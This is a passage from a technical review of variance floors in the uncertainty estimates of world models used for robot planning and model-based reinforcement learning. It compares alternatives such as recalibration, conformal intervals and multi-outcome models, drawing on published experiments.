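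Retuning λ doesn't restore the lost contrast. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues adjusted λ automatically to keep the average penalty near a fixed target. If a floor doubled the average u, this method would roughly halve both λ and the penalty on actions whose u was already above the floor.

Lu and colleagues also found that the penalty's shape matters, as well as its ranking of predictions. Squaring the combined standard deviation makes large penalties much larger relative to small ones. In a search for the best settings, the squared version never did well on a one-legged hopper but gave large gains on the cheetah. A floor also changes the shape, by reducing the differences among the smallest penalties, so it may affect the policy even when it leaves the most uncertain predictions unchanged. They did not test that change.

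### When the best policy is to fall over

A constant penalty cancels out only if every episode has the same length. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step, λ is 5 and a floor of 0.3 applies everywhere. Each step is then worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Walking for 1,000 steps earns −500, but falling over at once ends the episode with a total of only −0.5. With λ = 1, each step is worth 0.7, so the robot does better to keep walking. Lu and colleagues note that MOPO's creators tried both values of λ.

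*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes the simplest version of this problem. The system can move between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. It should keep moving if every reward is +1 and end the episode if every reward is −1.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured the effect in systems that learn by imitation. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In environments with several endings, they led to shorter episodes but fewer successes than rewards without this bias. Singh's policy that learned to end imagined episodes almost immediately is a similar case, but with an uncertainty penalty based on disagreement.

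Engineers can add a penalty for ending early or a bonus for each step survived, two remedies that *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) recommends for negative rewards in general. A bonus of λf per step would exactly cancel a floor's constant penalty, but it would not restore the differences between actions that the floor has hidden.

### Selective planning

A system can also use predicted variance to decide how far ahead to rely on its model. Abbas and colleagues estimate an action's value from rollouts of several lengths and take a weighted average. The weight of a rollout of h steps is

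w_h ∝ exp( −(σ₁² + … + σ_h²) / τ )

Here σ₁² is the predicted variance at the first step, summed over all components of the state, and τ controls how quickly uncertainty reduces the weight. The main experiments used τ = 0.1.

A floor adds variance at every step, so longer rollouts lose more weight. Suppose the state has four components, the model predicts almost no variance, and rollouts last from one to five steps:

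| Floor on each standard deviation | Weight of the one-step rollout | Weight of the five-step rollout | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 24% | 16% | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 38% | 8% | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 97% | almost 0 | 1.0 |

This may be a good response to an overconfident model. But if the floor applies in every state, the weights are the same everywhere, and the planning is no longer selective.

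Abbas and colleagues tested planning weighted by learned variance on Acrobot, a task in which a two-part arm has to swing itself upwards. With very small models of 4 or 16 hidden units, ordinary planning badly damaged learning. Weighting by the learned variance avoided this, and the system learned faster than one without a model. Training with the same loss but leaving out the weights did not help. Disagreement between models was not a good substitute for the learned variance, because performance collapsed later in training, probably as the models converged on similar wrong predictions. The system benefited from a variance that was higher where the model was worse, and a high floor would remove much of that variation.

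Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, use uncertainty to weight individual imagined steps when training a value estimate:

w = 1 / (σ + 1)

Real experience has a weight of 1, and a floor of 0.3 on σ would limit every imagined step to a weight of at most 0.77, so the system would learn relatively more from real experience. On a simulated running humanoid, learning was slower when every imagined step had a weight of 1 than when steps were weighted by uncertainty, and early in training it could be worse than with no model. With the uncertainty weights, extending rollouts from one step to six improved learning, and extending them to eight did not make it substantially worse. The comparison supports giving uncertain predictions less weight, but it doesn't test a floor.

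A third approach stops a rollout once uncertainty passes a threshold. If the threshold is a fixed number below the floor, every rollout stops at the first step. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) instead sets the threshold at a quantile of the uncertainty in the recorded data. A floor on that measure would also raise the threshold, so rollouts could continue.

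### More noise, more rollouts

A floor can change the choice even when it leaves the true order of the plans unchanged, because planners often estimate each plan's value from a limited number of rollouts. Suppose two plans differ in value by d, each rollout's value has a standard deviation of s, and the planner averages n independent rollouts per plan. The chance that it ranks them correctly is

Φ( d / (s√(2/n)) )

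For a 95% chance, it needs

n = 2 × (1.645 s / d)²

Doubling the noise therefore quadruples the number of rollouts. If the value is the final position and the plans differ by 0.5 m, the requirements for 25-step rollouts are:

| Standard deviation added per step | Spread after 25 steps | Rollouts needed per plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.5 m | 6 |
| 0.3 m | 1.5 m | 49 |
| 0.6 m | 3.0 m | 195 |

Rollouts add up quickly in planners that compare many plans. The planner in *When to Refine* (2026) scores 300 candidates in each of 5 or 15 rounds, so it evaluates up to 4,500 plans per decision. At 49 rollouts per plan, that would take up to 220,500 rollouts.

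Giving both plans the same random noise can reduce the number of rollouts needed to compare them. *Ranking and Selection* (2014) explains that this method, known as common random numbers, is more efficient when the plans' results are positively correlated. A correlation of ρ multiplies the number of rollouts needed by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.9 reduces it from 49 to 5. The benefit disappears if the same noise affects the two plans differently, as Chen and colleagues suspect it did in their tests.

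Estimating collision risk by counting collisions takes an especially large number of rollouts. If a plan has a 0.1% risk, 20 rollouts will contain a collision only about 2% of the time. A planner with a strict safety limit is therefore better off calculating its margin from the predicted variance, if the shape of the distribution is roughly right.

### Experiments that vary the spread and measure control

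Few experiments change only the minimum variance and then measure how well the system acts. Wellmer and Kwok came closest by adding noise of a fixed size to every prediction in a racing game. More recent work varies the spread of the predictions in other ways.

*Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model to generate extra training examples for a policy. It varies the sampling temperature and keeps the number of examples, the filtering and the policy's training the same.

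| Temperature | Success on robot-arm tasks | Score with a simulated cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0% | 897 |
| 0.2 | 67.3% | 917 |
| 0.4 | 69.8% | 938 |
| 0.8 | 59.6% | 875 |

Moderate randomness gave the best results on both benchmarks. Each figure averages only three training runs, but the differences on the robot-arm tasks are larger than the variation between runs. As in Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment, though, changing the temperature tests a floor only indirectly.

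*Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning* (2026) turns a visual world model's predictions into a map of where an object may be, and corrects the map's overconfidence by fitting a temperature to data. In one task, the uncorrected map was so concentrated that its average negative log-likelihood was 14.7, equivalent to giving the true location a probability of about 1 in 2.4 million. In a robot lifting task, the fitted temperatures were 1.5 for the front camera and 1.1 for the side camera, so a single floor for both views would have been a cruder correction.

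Better predictions do not always lead to better control. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model Training* (2026) compares two world models of the ANYmal D robot. In one example, the first model's rollout collapsed after 32 steps, while the second's stayed coherent for 160. Policies trained in the two models showed no clear difference. With both models, increasing the penalty weight λ did bring the imagined reward closer to the reward in a separate simulator, but it also lowered the imagined reward.

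*HopCast* (2025) replaced the Gaussian ensemble in PETS with a model designed to be better calibrated, and control performance on four standard tasks stayed about the same. PETS chooses plans by their average reward, so certainty equivalence would predict this result for tasks without sharp cliffs. Ensembles that predicted no variance also balanced a pole on a cart well, but they did worse on tasks with more complex states.

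## How much information does a floor cost, and how high should it be?

A variance floor set too high discards information the model had, and one set too low leaves the model overconfident. KL divergence measures both losses in nats, but a planner's losses may follow a different pattern.

### The cost of stating the wrong spread

Suppose a model's errors are Gaussian, average zero and have a standard deviation of t, but the model states a standard deviation of s. Its average negative log-likelihood is then higher than if it had stated t, and the difference is the KL divergence between the true and the stated distribution:

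D = log(s/t) + t²/(2s²) − ½

This is zero when s equals t. When the stated spread is too wide, the first term dominates and the information loss grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the larger spread to the smaller. When it is too narrow, the second term dominates and the loss grows with the square of that ratio.

| Ratio between the two standard deviations | Cost if the stated spread is too wide | Cost if it is too narrow |
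|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.009 nats | 0.010 nats |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 47 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 4,995 |

In the car's case, the predicted and actual standard deviations of its errors differ by a factor of three. If the car predicts 0.3 m when the actual value is 0.1 m, it loses 0.65 nats, which means the probability density it gives to a typical outcome falls by about half. If it predicts 0.1 m when the actual value is 0.3 m, it loses 2.9 nats, and the density falls by a factor of 18.

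This asymmetry is a reason to set the floor somewhat too high rather than too low. Suppose the car's model gives a standard deviation of 0.1 m everywhere, which is right on motorways but three times too small in towns. A floor of 0.3 m loses 0.65 nats on each motorway prediction and gains 2.9 nats on each town prediction, so it improves the average once towns make up more than 18% of the predictions. If the errors in towns were ten times the stated value, a floor of 1 m would improve the average once towns made up more than 4%. When the standard deviation is wrong by only about 10%, overstating and understating it lose nearly the same amount of information, so there is little reason to err on either side.

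### Why a planner may need a different answer

The asymmetry comes from the negative log-likelihood, and other scores don't share it. As Strimmer Lab's *Evaluation* explains, every proper score has its own divergence, the extra loss that a forecaster should expect from stating the wrong distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Gneiting lists among the proper scores, compares the forecast's cumulative probabilities with the outcome. For two Gaussians with the same mean, its divergence works out as

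D = ( √(2(s² + t²)) − s − t ) / √π

Swapping s and t doesn't change the penalty. It is 0.027 m both for stating 0.3 m when the true spread is 0.1 m and for stating 0.1 m when the true spread is 0.3 m. Both scores are lowest when the stated spread is the true one, but they penalize the two mistakes in different proportions.

A planner's losses depend on what it could have done instead. The car, for example, can take a narrow gap or a slower route. The gap's true value is 9.5 if the standard deviation of the car's errors is 0.1 m, and 5.0 if it is 0.3 m. The slower route is practically safe in both cases.

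| Value of the slower route | Loss from stating 0.3 m when the truth is 0.1 m | Loss from stating 0.1 m when the truth is 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

Overconfidence is the worse mistake when there is a good alternative route, but excessive caution is eight times as bad when the alternative is poor, even though the errors and stated spreads are the same in both rows. If touching something also injured somebody, overconfidence would again be the worse mistake.

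### Robots that freeze in crowds

The best-known harm from excessive caution is the "freezing robot" problem. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes it for robots that move among pedestrians. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe and the robot stops.

A wide predicted spread can easily cause this. Suppose the robot predicts where each person will be by adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 m at each step, plans 25 steps ahead and stays two standard deviations away from each predicted position. By the last step, the standard deviation is 1.5 m, and each person blocks a circle of 28 m². With 0.1 m per step, the circle is only 3 m², but six people could still block nearly 19 m². Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this growth an "uncertainty explosion" and notes that other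 researchers tried to prevent it with better models of individual pedestrians or direct limits on the predicted spread.

Trautman argues that neither remedy can work in a dense enough crowd. Even if the robot knows exactly where every person will walk, its path has to run through the space they leave free, and that space shrinks as the crowd grows. Adding uncertainty can only make the robot's best path worse. For example, a robot that meets a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder will go all the way around them, even if they would let it through.

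People get through crowds because they make room for one another. Trautman's method, interacting Gaussian processes, therefore treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot, then lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two of them come close to each other. The robot follows its path in the most probable combination. If somebody doesn't give way, new measurements outweigh the assumption that they will, and the robot goes around them.

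Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, 2013). The robot had to travel 6 m through a 20 m² area full of people who followed no script. If it came within 1 m of a person and neither was managing to avoid a collision, an operator stopped it and the team counted the run as unsafe.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
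| No cooperation, detailed prediction of each person's goals | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperation, simple prediction of each person | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperation, detailed prediction of each person's goals | 108 | 19% |

The planner that didn't model cooperation often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd, and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do that safely. Modelling cooperation reduced unsafe runs more than predicting individuals in detail did. But all three planners consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre.

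A fourth planner drove straight ahead at the highest speed that kept the predicted collision risk acceptable. It was always safe, but it stopped in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre and had to wait for people to leave. Human operators steering the same robot did better than every planner at all densities.

These results show that narrowing the spread does not fully prevent freezing, but a wide spread may still contribute to it. Trautman accepts that limiting the spread can help in thinner crowds, and the cafeteria trial did not vary it. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) names overly conservative predictions as one cause of freezing, while agreeing that perfect predictions would not prevent it. Some freezing can also be avoided without any cooperation. The planner in *Frozone* (2020), for crowds of up to one person per square metre, identifies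 which pedestrians are likely to trap the robot and steers away from them early.

### High variance in a method that trains on imagined data

Too wide a spread can also spoil the data a policy learns from. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) investigates why this may have happened to Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), a widely used method. MBPO trains an ensemble of Gaussian networks, uses it to generate short rollouts from recorded states, and trains a policy on a mixture of real and generated steps. In these experiments, 95% of the training data was generated.

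On one common set of simulated robot tasks, MBPO matches or beats soft actor-critic (SAC), the same learning method without a world model. On another set, MBPO fails on seven of 15 tasks, often doing no better than a random policy, although both sets use the same physics engine.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found two causes of MBPO's failure. First, each network predicts the state and the reward together, and the difference in scale between them kept it from learning the reward properly. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the imagined rewards were close to zero, so the system greatly underestimated the value of its actions. Second, the networks predict the change in the state rather than the next state itself. On the humanoid task, this coincided with a much higher predicted variance than on a walking task where MBPO succeeds.

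The two researchers normalised the states and rewards separately and made the networks predict the next state directly. Neither change was enough alone, but with both, the method learned five of the seven failed tasks and did better on them than SAC. On the other two, which involve a hopping robot, the variance also fell but the policy didn't improve enough.

This is evidence that high variance and poor learning can occur together, but weaker evidence that the variance caused the poor learning. Changing what a network predicts also changes its mean predictions, and the researchers plotted the variances for only one training run. Part of the drop may also come from the networks' use of normalised values, because an error of 5 cm is large compared with how far a robot moves in one step but small compared with the whole range of its positions.

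These experiments used no floor, but they give reason for caution about using one with this kind of method, because a floor would add noise to nearly all the data the policy learns from.

### Detecting faulty sensors by surprise

A test like the one Kalman filters use to reject outliers can also reveal a failed sensor. Suppose the car raises an alarm when a measurement is more than three stated standard deviations from its prediction. The car's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and it must detect when a sensor suddenly reads 1.5 m too far.

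| Stated standard deviation | Alarm threshold | False alarms per 1,000 good measurements | Chance of detecting the fault at each measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 317 | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 m | 0.6 m | 46 | 99.9% |
| 0.3 m | 0.9 m | 2.7 | 97.7% |
| 0.5 m | 1.5 m | less than 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.9 m | 2.7 m | practically 0 | 0.003% |

If the floor is too low, the alarm goes off constantly, and if it is too high, the system misses real faults. Even at the correct value, a car that takes ten measurements a second would have a false alarm about every 37 seconds, so it should wait for several suspicious measurements before it switches a sensor off.

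In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues tested a related idea with DreamerV3 in simulated driving. They defined surprise as the KL divergence between the codes DreamerV3 predicts and those it computes once the sensor data arrive, and found that surprise rose as they added more noise to the sensors.

When some inputs are unusually surprising, their system looks for a combination of sensors that gives less surprise and acts on those alone. The team also trained the model with sensors randomly missing, because otherwise a missing sensor would itself be surprising. In tests with up to five failed sensors and at least one working, this generally preserved driving performance better than the unmodified system, whose performance often collapsed.

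DreamerV3's discrete floor caps the measured surprise for each code. The supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* lists the usual 1% uniform share, which sets the cap at about 8 nats. Raising the share to 10% would lower the cap to 5.1 nats, and 50% would lower it to 1.7, making severe faults harder to distinguish from mild ones. With no uniform share, one unexpected code from a healthy sensor could produce a huge surprise. The team kept the share at 1%, so the paper's results don't show which value detects faults best.

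A system can avoid this dependence on the floor by setting its threshold from observed behaviour instead of the stated variance. For cars with only one sensor, Zollicoffer and colleagues measured the model's reconstruction error on normal images and rejected any image whose error was more than five standard deviations above the average. If those errors were Gaussian, the rule would reject about one normal image in 3.5 million. For some heavy-tailed distributions, it could reject up to one in 26, so engineers need to count false alarms on real data.

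False alarms matter because the system drives on its own predictions after it rejects an image, and those predictions drift from reality. A more serious risk is that a real event, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, can be as surprising as a broken camera. The team therefore pairs the filter with a cautious response, such as pulling over. In one test with an unfamiliar event, the car failed in every run without such a response, in 63% of runs with the response alone, and in 8% when the filter also protected the model's internal state.

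### Setting the floor from sensor precision

The simplest floor is the sensor's precision, which an engineer can find by measuring a stationary object repeatedly. This is a sensible minimum, because measurements cannot show that a model is more precise than the sensor, but it doesn't account for the model's own errors. If the car's sensor is accurate to 0.02 m and its predictions are off by 0.3 m, the floor is 15 times too low, and the formula gives an information loss of 109 nats. Some systems also add the sensor's noise separately when they compare a prediction with a measurement, so using this floor would count the noise twice.

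Trautman describes earlier planners that kept the predicted spread at the level of the measurement noise however far ahead they looked, on the grounds that the robot would replan with fresh measurements before it got close to anyone. The measurement noise was therefore a ceiling on the spread as well as a floor, which understates the uncertainty of any plan that the robot can't revise in time.

### Setting it from held-out errors

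Errors on recordings that the model did not train on are a more direct guide. If an engineer wants the lowest negative log-likelihood, setting the derivative to zero gives a condition for the best variance floor m:

m = average squared error of the held-out predictions whose stated variance is below m

Suppose the held-out predictions fall into three groups of equal size:

| Stated standard deviation | Standard deviation of the errors | Stated standard deviation with the best floor |
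|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 0.20 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.20 m | 0.30 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.60 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |

The floor affects the first two groups, so m is (0.04 + 0.09)/2 = 0.065 m², which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.25 m. This is slightly too wide for the first group and slightly too narrow for the second.

A floor shared by several variables loses more information the more their errors differ in size. If one variable has errors of 0.01 and another has errors of 0.1, in normalised units, the best shared floor is 0.071. With that floor, each prediction of the first variable loses 1.5 nats and each prediction of the second loses 0.15. A separate floor for each variable would avoid both losses.

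Errors also grow with the horizon, so each horizon needs its own floor. A planner that samples rollouts should add only the increase in variance at each step, because the rollout already includes the noise from earlier steps. For example, if the mean squared position error is 0.09 m² after one step and 0.25 m² after two, and earlier errors carry over unchanged, the planner should add 0.16 m² at the second step.

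This method needs enough independent recordings. With n independent Gaussian errors, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by a fraction of about 1/√(2n), which is 16% for 20 errors and 5% for 200. Long rollouts use up recordings quickly, and successive errors within one rollout are not independent. The values are also valid only for the model and situations tested. Singh's correction factors for the walking robot did not transfer between models, and a planner may steer into states where the held-out errors are a poor guide to the model's accuracy.

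### Letting training set it

A learned floor is convenient when a model has many variables, because it needs no separate calculation. But if it trains on the same outcomes as the mean, it can fall along with the variances, as the limits in PETS can. If it instead trained on held-out outcomes with the rest of the model frozen, it would settle at a value that satisfies the condition above. It would then have the same strengths and weaknesses as a floor that an engineer calculates from held-out errors.

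### Testing several heights on the real task

None of these methods accounts for the planner's potential losses. The remaining option is to run the whole system at several heights and keep the one that performs best, much as Ha and Schmidhuber did with temperature. The results automatically include the effects of slower routes, frozen robots and false alarms.

It also needs many trials, particularly if failures are rare. Suppose the right floor would halve the rate of failed runs from 5% to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an engineer needs about 900 runs at each height. The cafeteria team took about three months to collect 488 runs, so comparing five heights at that pace would take more than two years.

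Testing only half, one and two times the held-out value would cut the testing time to about 17 months, which is still long enough that most engineers would have to run the comparison in a simulator. The best height in a simulator may depend on the simulator's mistakes. The height that scores best was also probably partly lucky, like the best-looking of many plans, so its score needs to be confirmed in fresh runs. A new model, planner or task can change the best height and make another round of tests necessary.

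## What can a floor not fix, and what do the alternatives achieve?

A fixed floor raises any variance below a chosen value to that value. It doesn't change the model's best guesses, the shape of its predicted distributions or any variance already above the floor. Other methods can correct errors in some of these, but most need more data, more computation or a new model.

### Errors that a floor leaves in place

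Suppose the car's model places the vehicle ahead 1 m too far forward on average, with a random error of only 0.1 m. A floor of about 1 m makes the stated spread match the typical error. But the planner then treats the vehicle as equally likely to be nearer or farther than predicted, when it is almost always nearer. Even the best floor loses 2.3 nats per prediction compared with correcting the mean.

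A floor also can't add a separate outcome to a Gaussian. Suppose the vehicle will either carry straight on or move 4 m to the left to take an exit, and the model predicts only the straight path. With a floor of 0.3 m, the exit is 13 standard deviations from the predicted path. A floor of 2 m puts it two standard deviations away, but only 20% of sampled positions lie within 0.5 m of the straight path and 3% within 0.5 m of the exit. Another 3% lie within 0.5 m of the point 4 m to the right, where there is no exit.

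A predicted variance can be above the floor and still be too small. If the model predicts a standard deviation of 0.4 m at a junction where its errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 m, a floor of 0.3 m doesn't change the prediction, and still only 26% of errors fall within one predicted standard deviation.

In *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024) show how a variance can mislead a planner in both directions. In their test problem, an agent walks down a corridor, usually losing a point for each step to the right. If it reaches the end when a status light is at full brightness, the prize lights come on and it can earn 3 points for a step. Nothing is random, but the lights follow a pattern that the models are too simple to represent.

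The models therefore predict high variance for the status light at every step, although the light rarely affects the reward. A planner that relied less on rollouts with high total variance learned no better than an agent without a model.

The models also predict each prize light separately, with a probability of 1/3 that it is on. The predicted chance of winning on arrival is therefore 1/9 with two prize lights and 1/59,049 with ten, although the task is the same. With ten lights, the predicted reward has almost no variance, and a planner that relied on low-variance rewards did worse than an agent without a model. A floor on each light's variance would not help, because that variance is already about 0.22 and the error comes from treating the lights as independent.

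Talvitie and colleagues' alternative, bounding-box inference, tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the rollout and ignores the probabilities. The planner relies less on a rollout if the range is wide. They found that this reliably helped the planner decide when to use the model.

### The case for keeping a floor

A floor takes a line or two of code and almost no computation. An engineer who knows the sensor's precision can choose a rough value without extra recordings, but finding the best value requires measuring the model's errors on held-out data.

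Even a roughly chosen floor prevents the worst losses. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 m but its predicted standard deviation falls to 1 mm, the loss is about 45,000 nats per prediction. A floor of 0.1 m, which is three times too low, reduces the loss to 2.9 nats.

Fitting the variance to held-out recordings, as Jordahn and colleagues did, preserves more of the difference between easy and hard cases than a floor does. A floor is still useful as a lower limit in states those recordings don't cover.

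The alternatives change different parts of the system:

| Method | What it changes | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained ensemble | Disagreement between models | Training and running several models |
| Recalibration | Stated probabilities | Held-out recordings |
| Conformal intervals | Width of the intervals | Held-out recordings that resemble deployment |
| Model of several outcomes | Shape of the predictions | A new model and training method |
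| Training for growth with the horizon | Spread of distant predictions | Retraining |
| Filtering rollouts | Which imagined data the policy learns from | A few small networks |
| Pessimism in the planner | Scores of uncertain plans | Several predictors and a penalty weight to tune |

### Separately trained ensembles

Training the members of an ensemble separately lets them make different mistakes. In Singh's tests on the walking robot, separate training halved the ratio of error to disagreement. When each member also continued from its own predictions, 60% of the true values over 100 steps fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 46% for members that shared a trunk. These figures come from only four test stretches, and the separate models also had more parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training them separately.

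Adding members to an ensemble can't reveal an error that all of them share, and neither can a floor on each member's variance. The floor doesn't hide disagreement between members, though. It reduces the contrast between high and low disagreement only if the system adds variance and disagreement together, as some reward penalties do.

### Recalibration on held-out data

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) proposed adding a correction step to any system that plans with a probabilistic model. The system collects experience, trains its model on part of it, and then uses the rest to learn how often outcomes fall below each quantile the model predicts.

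For example, if the car's predicted standard deviation is 0.1 m but its errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 m, only 74% of outcomes fall below the position that is predicted to exceed 97.5% of them. The correction maps 97.5% to 74% and adjusts every other probability level in the same way. The planner uses the corrected probabilities, and the cycle repeats with the new experience collected.

Malik and colleagues proved that, for discrete states, a policy's average value under a calibrated model equals its true average value. But a planner compares many policies, and a model calibrated for one may not be calibrated for the others. A calibrated model's predictions can also be too vague to help choose between actions, like those of a weather forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day.

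They tested recalibration on a simpler decision problem, in which an algorithm sees a description of each case and picks one of several options. The algorithm, LinUCB, favours options whose reward could plausibly be high, so its choices depend directly on how uncertain it is. The table shows the total reward over 2,000 cases, averaged over 10 trials.

| Data | LinUCB | With recalibration | Best possible |
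|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (synthetic) | 1,210 | 1,210 | 1,232 |
| Beta (synthetic) | 1,176 | 1,175 | 1,202 |
| Mushroom | 1,429 | 1,676 | 3,122 |
| Covertype | 558 | 678 | 1,200 |
| Adult | 131 | 199 | 1,200 |
| Census | 208 | 604 | 1,200 |

Recalibration made no difference on the synthetic data, which fit LinUCB's assumption that rewards are linear. It helped on the four real datasets, although the mushroom results varied widely between trials. The experiment isolates the effect of recalibration well because the rest of the algorithm stayed the same. But it involves no rollouts, and the recalibrated algorithm still earned at most 56% of the best possible reward on real data. A floor above all of LinUCB's uncertainties would have given every option the same bonus, so the uncertainties would no longer have affected its choices.

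Malik and colleagues report state-of-the-art performance on a simulated running cheetah, using half as many samples as PETS. *HopCast* also tested a model designed for better calibration inside PETS, but that model replaced the whole ensemble rather than correcting its probabilities, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of calibration.

A floor can make recalibration easier if the program applies it first. In standard double-precision arithmetic, any outcome more than about eight stated standard deviations above the mean has a cumulative probability that rounds to exactly 1, so recalibration can't distinguish between errors beyond that point. A collapsed variance would put nearly all outcomes near 0 or 1. A floor applied after recalibration may widen predictions that recalibration had already made accurate.

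### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction produces intervals with guaranteed coverage, without assuming that errors are Gaussian. In its common "split" form, an engineer sets aside n cases and calculates a score for each:

score = |outcome − predicted mean| / stated standard deviation

For 90% coverage, the engineer sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. If this score is q, each new interval extends q stated standard deviations on either side of the mean. The new outcome falls inside the interval with a probability of at least 90%.

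The guarantee requires the new case and the reserved cases to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Successive steps of one drive are not exchangeable, so each case has to be a whole episode, as Singh points out. A finite interval then needs at least 9 episodes for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%. A car whose risk of leaving the interval must be at most 0.1% would need at least 999 drives.

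The guarantee is also an average over situations, and a collapsed variance can make it almost useless. Suppose the car's errors always have a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The model states this correctly in 85% of cases, but in the other 15% it states 1 mm. With plenty of data, the 90% intervals are:

| Floor on the standard deviation used in the score | Interval in correct cases | Coverage there | Interval in collapsed cases | Coverage there |
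|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ±39 m | 100% | ±0.13 m | 33% |
| 0.1 m | ±0.64 m | 97% | ±0.21 m | 52% |
| 0.3 m | ±0.49 m | 90% | ±0.49 m | 90% |

Overall coverage is 90% in every row. The floor does not affect the guarantee if the engineer chooses it in advance, but it prevents a few collapsed variances from distorting all the intervals. But if the floor were above every stated value, all the intervals would be equally wide, even if some situations were harder to predict.

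### What happens when the planner changes the situations

Planning can break the guarantee because it changes the mix of states and actions. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* measures this with a released visual world model and 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm that picked, pushed and folded objects. The calibration cases favoured small movements and the test cases favoured large ones, for which the model's errors are larger. With a target of 90%, coverage was:

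| Strength of the shift | Ordinary conformal intervals | Reweighted intervals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Mild | 81.6% | 90.6% |
| Moderate | 69.0% | 91.8% |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% |

The reweighted version counts each calibration case according to how much more common it will be under the new policy. The weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish the old states and actions from the new ones, which requires examples of the new states and actions but not their outcomes. For the moderate shift, reweighting made the intervals 27% wider.

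The correction uses the data less efficiently. Under the strong shift, 500 weighted cases provided about as much information as 73 unweighted ones. Capping the weights at five raised that number to 125 but reduced coverage to 83.8%.

The world model was the same throughout, so the experiment isolates the effect of calibration on coverage. The test was easy, because the classifier's only input was the property that defined the shift. A real planner may change many properties at once, or choose movements that the recordings don't contain. No weighting can work for such missing movements. The guarantee covers single steps rather than whole rollouts, and assumes that the laws of motion stay the same. The experiment did not test whether the better intervals improve a robot's decisions.

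*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* tests planning with a method called OCULAR, which uses camera images to judge which calibration cases resemble the robot's surroundings, so it can set a different uncertainty for each place. In 30 simulated runs on each of four maps, robots using OCULAR slowed down where uncertainty was high and reached all their goals without colliding. An earlier method, LUCCa, did about as well but needed calibration data from the map it was tested on, while OCULAR used data only from the other three. The comparison shows that calibration can transfer between similar places, but it doesn't measure how much calibration improves planning.

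### Models that represent several outcomes

WIMLE, a system by Aghabozorgi and colleagues, can both predict distinct futures and weight them by confidence. Its world model takes a state, an action and random noise, and outputs one possible next state and reward. Different noise can lead to different outcomes, such as carrying straight on or taking the exit.

In training, the model generates several predictions for each recorded transition, and only the one closest to the real outcome counts towards the loss. If the model generated only one, this would be the sampled loss, which is lowest at zero variance. Generating several lets the others cover different outcomes without a penalty.

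WIMLE trains seven such models and draws four predictions from each, making 28 predictions for every imagined step. When it learns the values of actions, it weights each step by 1/(σ + 1), where σ is the standard deviation of those predictions. Aghabozorgi and colleagues justify this weighting with a theorem that, for linear value estimates, the most efficient weight is proportional to 1/σ². But raising σ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the theorem's weight by a factor of 100 and WIMLE's by a factor of only about 1.8.

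WIMLE was tested on 40 simulated control tasks, with 10 training runs for each. These results cover 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies, and separately the dog and humanoid tasks among them. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, and the maximum is 1.

| System | All 16 tasks, 500,000 steps | All 16 tasks, 1 million | Dog and humanoid, 500,000 | Dog and humanoid, 1 million |
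|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIMLE | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| SimbaV2 (no world model) | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| BRO (no world model) | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

WIMLE's main advantage is that it learns faster. After a million steps, its lead over the best systems without a world model is small. On HumanoidBench, a set of harder humanoid tasks, it solved 8 of 14, compared with 5 for SimbaV2 and 4 for BRO.

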